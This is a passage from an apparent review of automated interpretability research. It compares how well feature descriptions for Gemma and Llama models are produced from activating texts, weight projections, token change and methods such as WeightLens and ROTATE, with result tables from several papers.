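Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of evidence for describing features: texts that activate the feature, the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in its vocabulary projection, and *token change*. Token change requires running the model. They forced a feature to a high activation on 32 random prompts and listed the tokens whose logits changed most. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions.

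They tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the target model wrote one set of texts with the feature turned up and two more sets, each with a different random feature turned up instead. A judge had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

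Each cell below gives the percentage that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. Residual features describe the model's running internal activity, and MLP features and neurons belong to single layers that update that activity.

| Evidence | Gemma 2, residual SAE features | Gemma 2, MLP SAE features | Llama 3.1, residual SAE features | Llama 3.1 Instruct, neurons |
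|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| Texts and projection | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 86.7 / 40.7 |
| Texts and token change | 67.0 / 61.9 | 56.4 / 46.2 | 37.2 / 68.0 | 87.2 / 41.7 |
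| All three | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

The margins of error are two to three points. Among descriptions made from a single source, those from activating texts scored highest on every input test. On the output test, descriptions from projection scored higher than those from texts for three of the four kinds of feature, though only by two points for Gemma's MLP features. For the fourth kind, Llama's residual features, descriptions from texts scored almost eight points higher. For Llama's neurons, descriptions from texts did little better than guessing on the output test.

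The fourth row is closest to VERBA's comparison because it adds weights to examples. Surprisingly, adding the projection mostly helped on the input test, where the projection alone had done worse than the texts. It raised input scores by 1 to 10 points and changed output scores by −3 to +4. Perhaps the tokens helped GPT-4o mini decide which of several things the texts had in common was relevant. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, 41% were similar. In 23% the projection gave a more general concept than the texts, in another 23% the two covered complementary aspects, and 13% had no clear relation. One feature that responded to political events promoted words for days, weeks and months, much like the invented neuron.

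On Gemma's features, adding token change to the texts raised the output score by 11 to 13 points, several times as much as adding the projection. Here, as in Liu and Yang's experiment, running the model helped more than reading its weights. But adding token change didn't help on Llama's residual features, and for Llama's neurons no combination in the table beat projection alone on the output test.

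Weights can also help find inputs that activate a feature but are missing from a dataset. Some SAE features are "dead", meaning that no text in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 dead features from Gemma, using the tokens and descriptions that projection and token change had produced. The prompts activated 62% of the residual features and 9% of the MLP features. Some of these successes may be due to the number of attempts, which was about 1,600 per feature. Still, weights should in theory have an advantage over samples for rare behaviour like this.

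### WeightLens: descriptions without example texts

WeightLens, a method from Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, needs no dataset and no explainer. It works on *transcoders*, which are networks trained to imitate one layer of a language model using many features, few of them active at once. For each feature, WeightLens does the following:

1. It projects the feature's input and output weights onto the vocabulary and keeps only tokens with exceptionally high scores.
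2. It finds features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and adds their tokens to the candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate input token alone, and keeps the tokens that activate the feature.

A standard language tool then merges forms of the same word. The last of the three steps means the method isn't purely weight-based, but one of the paper's examples shows why that step is needed. A feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "all", but the top tokens in its input projection are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. This feature gets much of its input from another feature in layer 18, whose projection correctly gives "All", "all" and "ALL".

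Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored descriptions of about 250 features per layer on four measures. *Clarity* is high if a language model can use the description to write text that activates the feature. *Responsiveness* is high if real texts that fit the description activate the feature more than other texts do, and *purity* if the feature rarely activates on anything else. *Faithfulness* measures whether changing the feature changes how often the concept appears in the model's output. These are averages over ten layers of Gemma:

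| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens, activating tokens only | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens, with promoted tokens added | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| From activating texts (the website Neuronpedia) | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| From activating texts (the method MaxAct*) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

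WeightLens scores higher on clarity, partly because the method already checks that the listed tokens activate the feature. It scores lower on purity, which means that the features also respond to things that aren't on the lists.

Rewriting by GPT-4o mini changed no average by more than 0.03. The model was prompted to look for a common theme and ignore unrelated tokens, which seems to have partly offset the harm from adding the promoted tokens, but the plain list of activating tokens was still clearer. For features that respond to particular words, then, the calculation accounted for nearly all of the explanations' quality, and the language model was not necessary.

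Many features don't respond to particular words. WeightLens produced a working description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. One feature in Gemma's layer 3 activates on Python code that draws plots. Its weights connect it to an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but these words don't activate it outside code, so WeightLens discards them. It keeps "receptor", which activates the feature but doesn't show that the feature is mainly for plotting code. Descriptions based on example texts also score poorly on the features that WeightLens can't describe.

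For such features, the same paper proposes CircuitLens, which traces an activation back through the model and shows the explainer only the words that contributed to it. With examples from 24 million tokens of text, its descriptions had an average clarity of 0.43. Adding WeightLens tokens raised this to 0.51. Using 2.3 billion tokens instead, and picking the strongest examples, raised it to 0.62, so the weights only partly made up for a shortage of good examples.

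### Features that no list of words describes

Liu and Deng measured how often a feature's weights point to a coherent set of words. To pass, a feature's top ten tokens had to be similar in both spelling and meaning, and its scores had to be concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models passed. The exact share depends on the cut-offs, which they set at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers remained when they changed the cut-offs. In Llama 3.1 8B, input weights pointed to coherent words mainly in the early layers and output weights mainly in the late ones, so a method that projects only output weights will find little in the early layers.

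The words usually matched the features' effects. Liu and Deng found that in 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a feature that had passed changed the logit of its top token more than switching off a comparable feature that had failed. Other features affect which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Switching these off disrupted the attention pattern, an effect that need not correspond to any list of words.

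A second problem is that one neuron's weights can mix several concepts, which turns the list of tokens into a jumble. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, separate them with a method called ROTATE. It starts from a neuron's weights w and searches for a nearby list v that minimises

1 − cos(w, v) − λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores)

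The cosine term keeps v close to w. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are near the average, which tends to happen when a list of weights represents a single concept. The constant λ sets the balance between the cosine term and kurtosis. After each search, ROTATE blocks the tokens it has found and starts again, 50 times in all. Taking the top tokens of the original projection, blocking them and repeating did no better than chance.

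A language model then describes each result, and another combines the descriptions into one. In a test on 150 Llama neurons, a judge saw a text that activated the neuron and chose which of two descriptions explained it better. ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons with a strong text-based method when the texts activated the neuron only moderately. They also beat descriptions based on both texts and ordinary projection on moderate activations, but nearly tied with them on the strongest ones. ROTATE's descriptions also used activating texts, so the test doesn't compare weights alone with examples, but it does show that input weights can reveal triggers that the 20 strongest examples miss.

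### From one feature to a whole model

Combining sources is good advice for describing a feature, but it may not apply to explaining a whole model. Vocabulary projection works because a language model stores a list of numbers for every word. A diabetes network has no such vocabulary, so projecting a hidden unit's output weights would show only whether the unit pushes towards "diabetic" or "not diabetic". The explainers in these experiments also received short lists of words that a program had calculated from the weights, whereas the explainers in VERBA received the raw numbers.

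Knowing what each feature does may not be enough to predict the model's answer, because the answer depends on the combined effect of many features. In the WeightLens comparison, all the descriptions had a faithfulness of about 0.04, probably because other features compensate when one changes. In Pando, descriptions of the most relevant SAE features did not help GPT-5.1 find the model's rule.

Descriptions of neurons and features also need less detail to pass their tests than explanations of a classifier do. The description "promotes units of time" can pass an output test without specifying how strong the effect is or when it occurs. An explanation of a diabetes classifier has to be specific enough to predict the output for a patient with glucose 130 and BMI 28, so it must give a threshold as well as say which variables matter.
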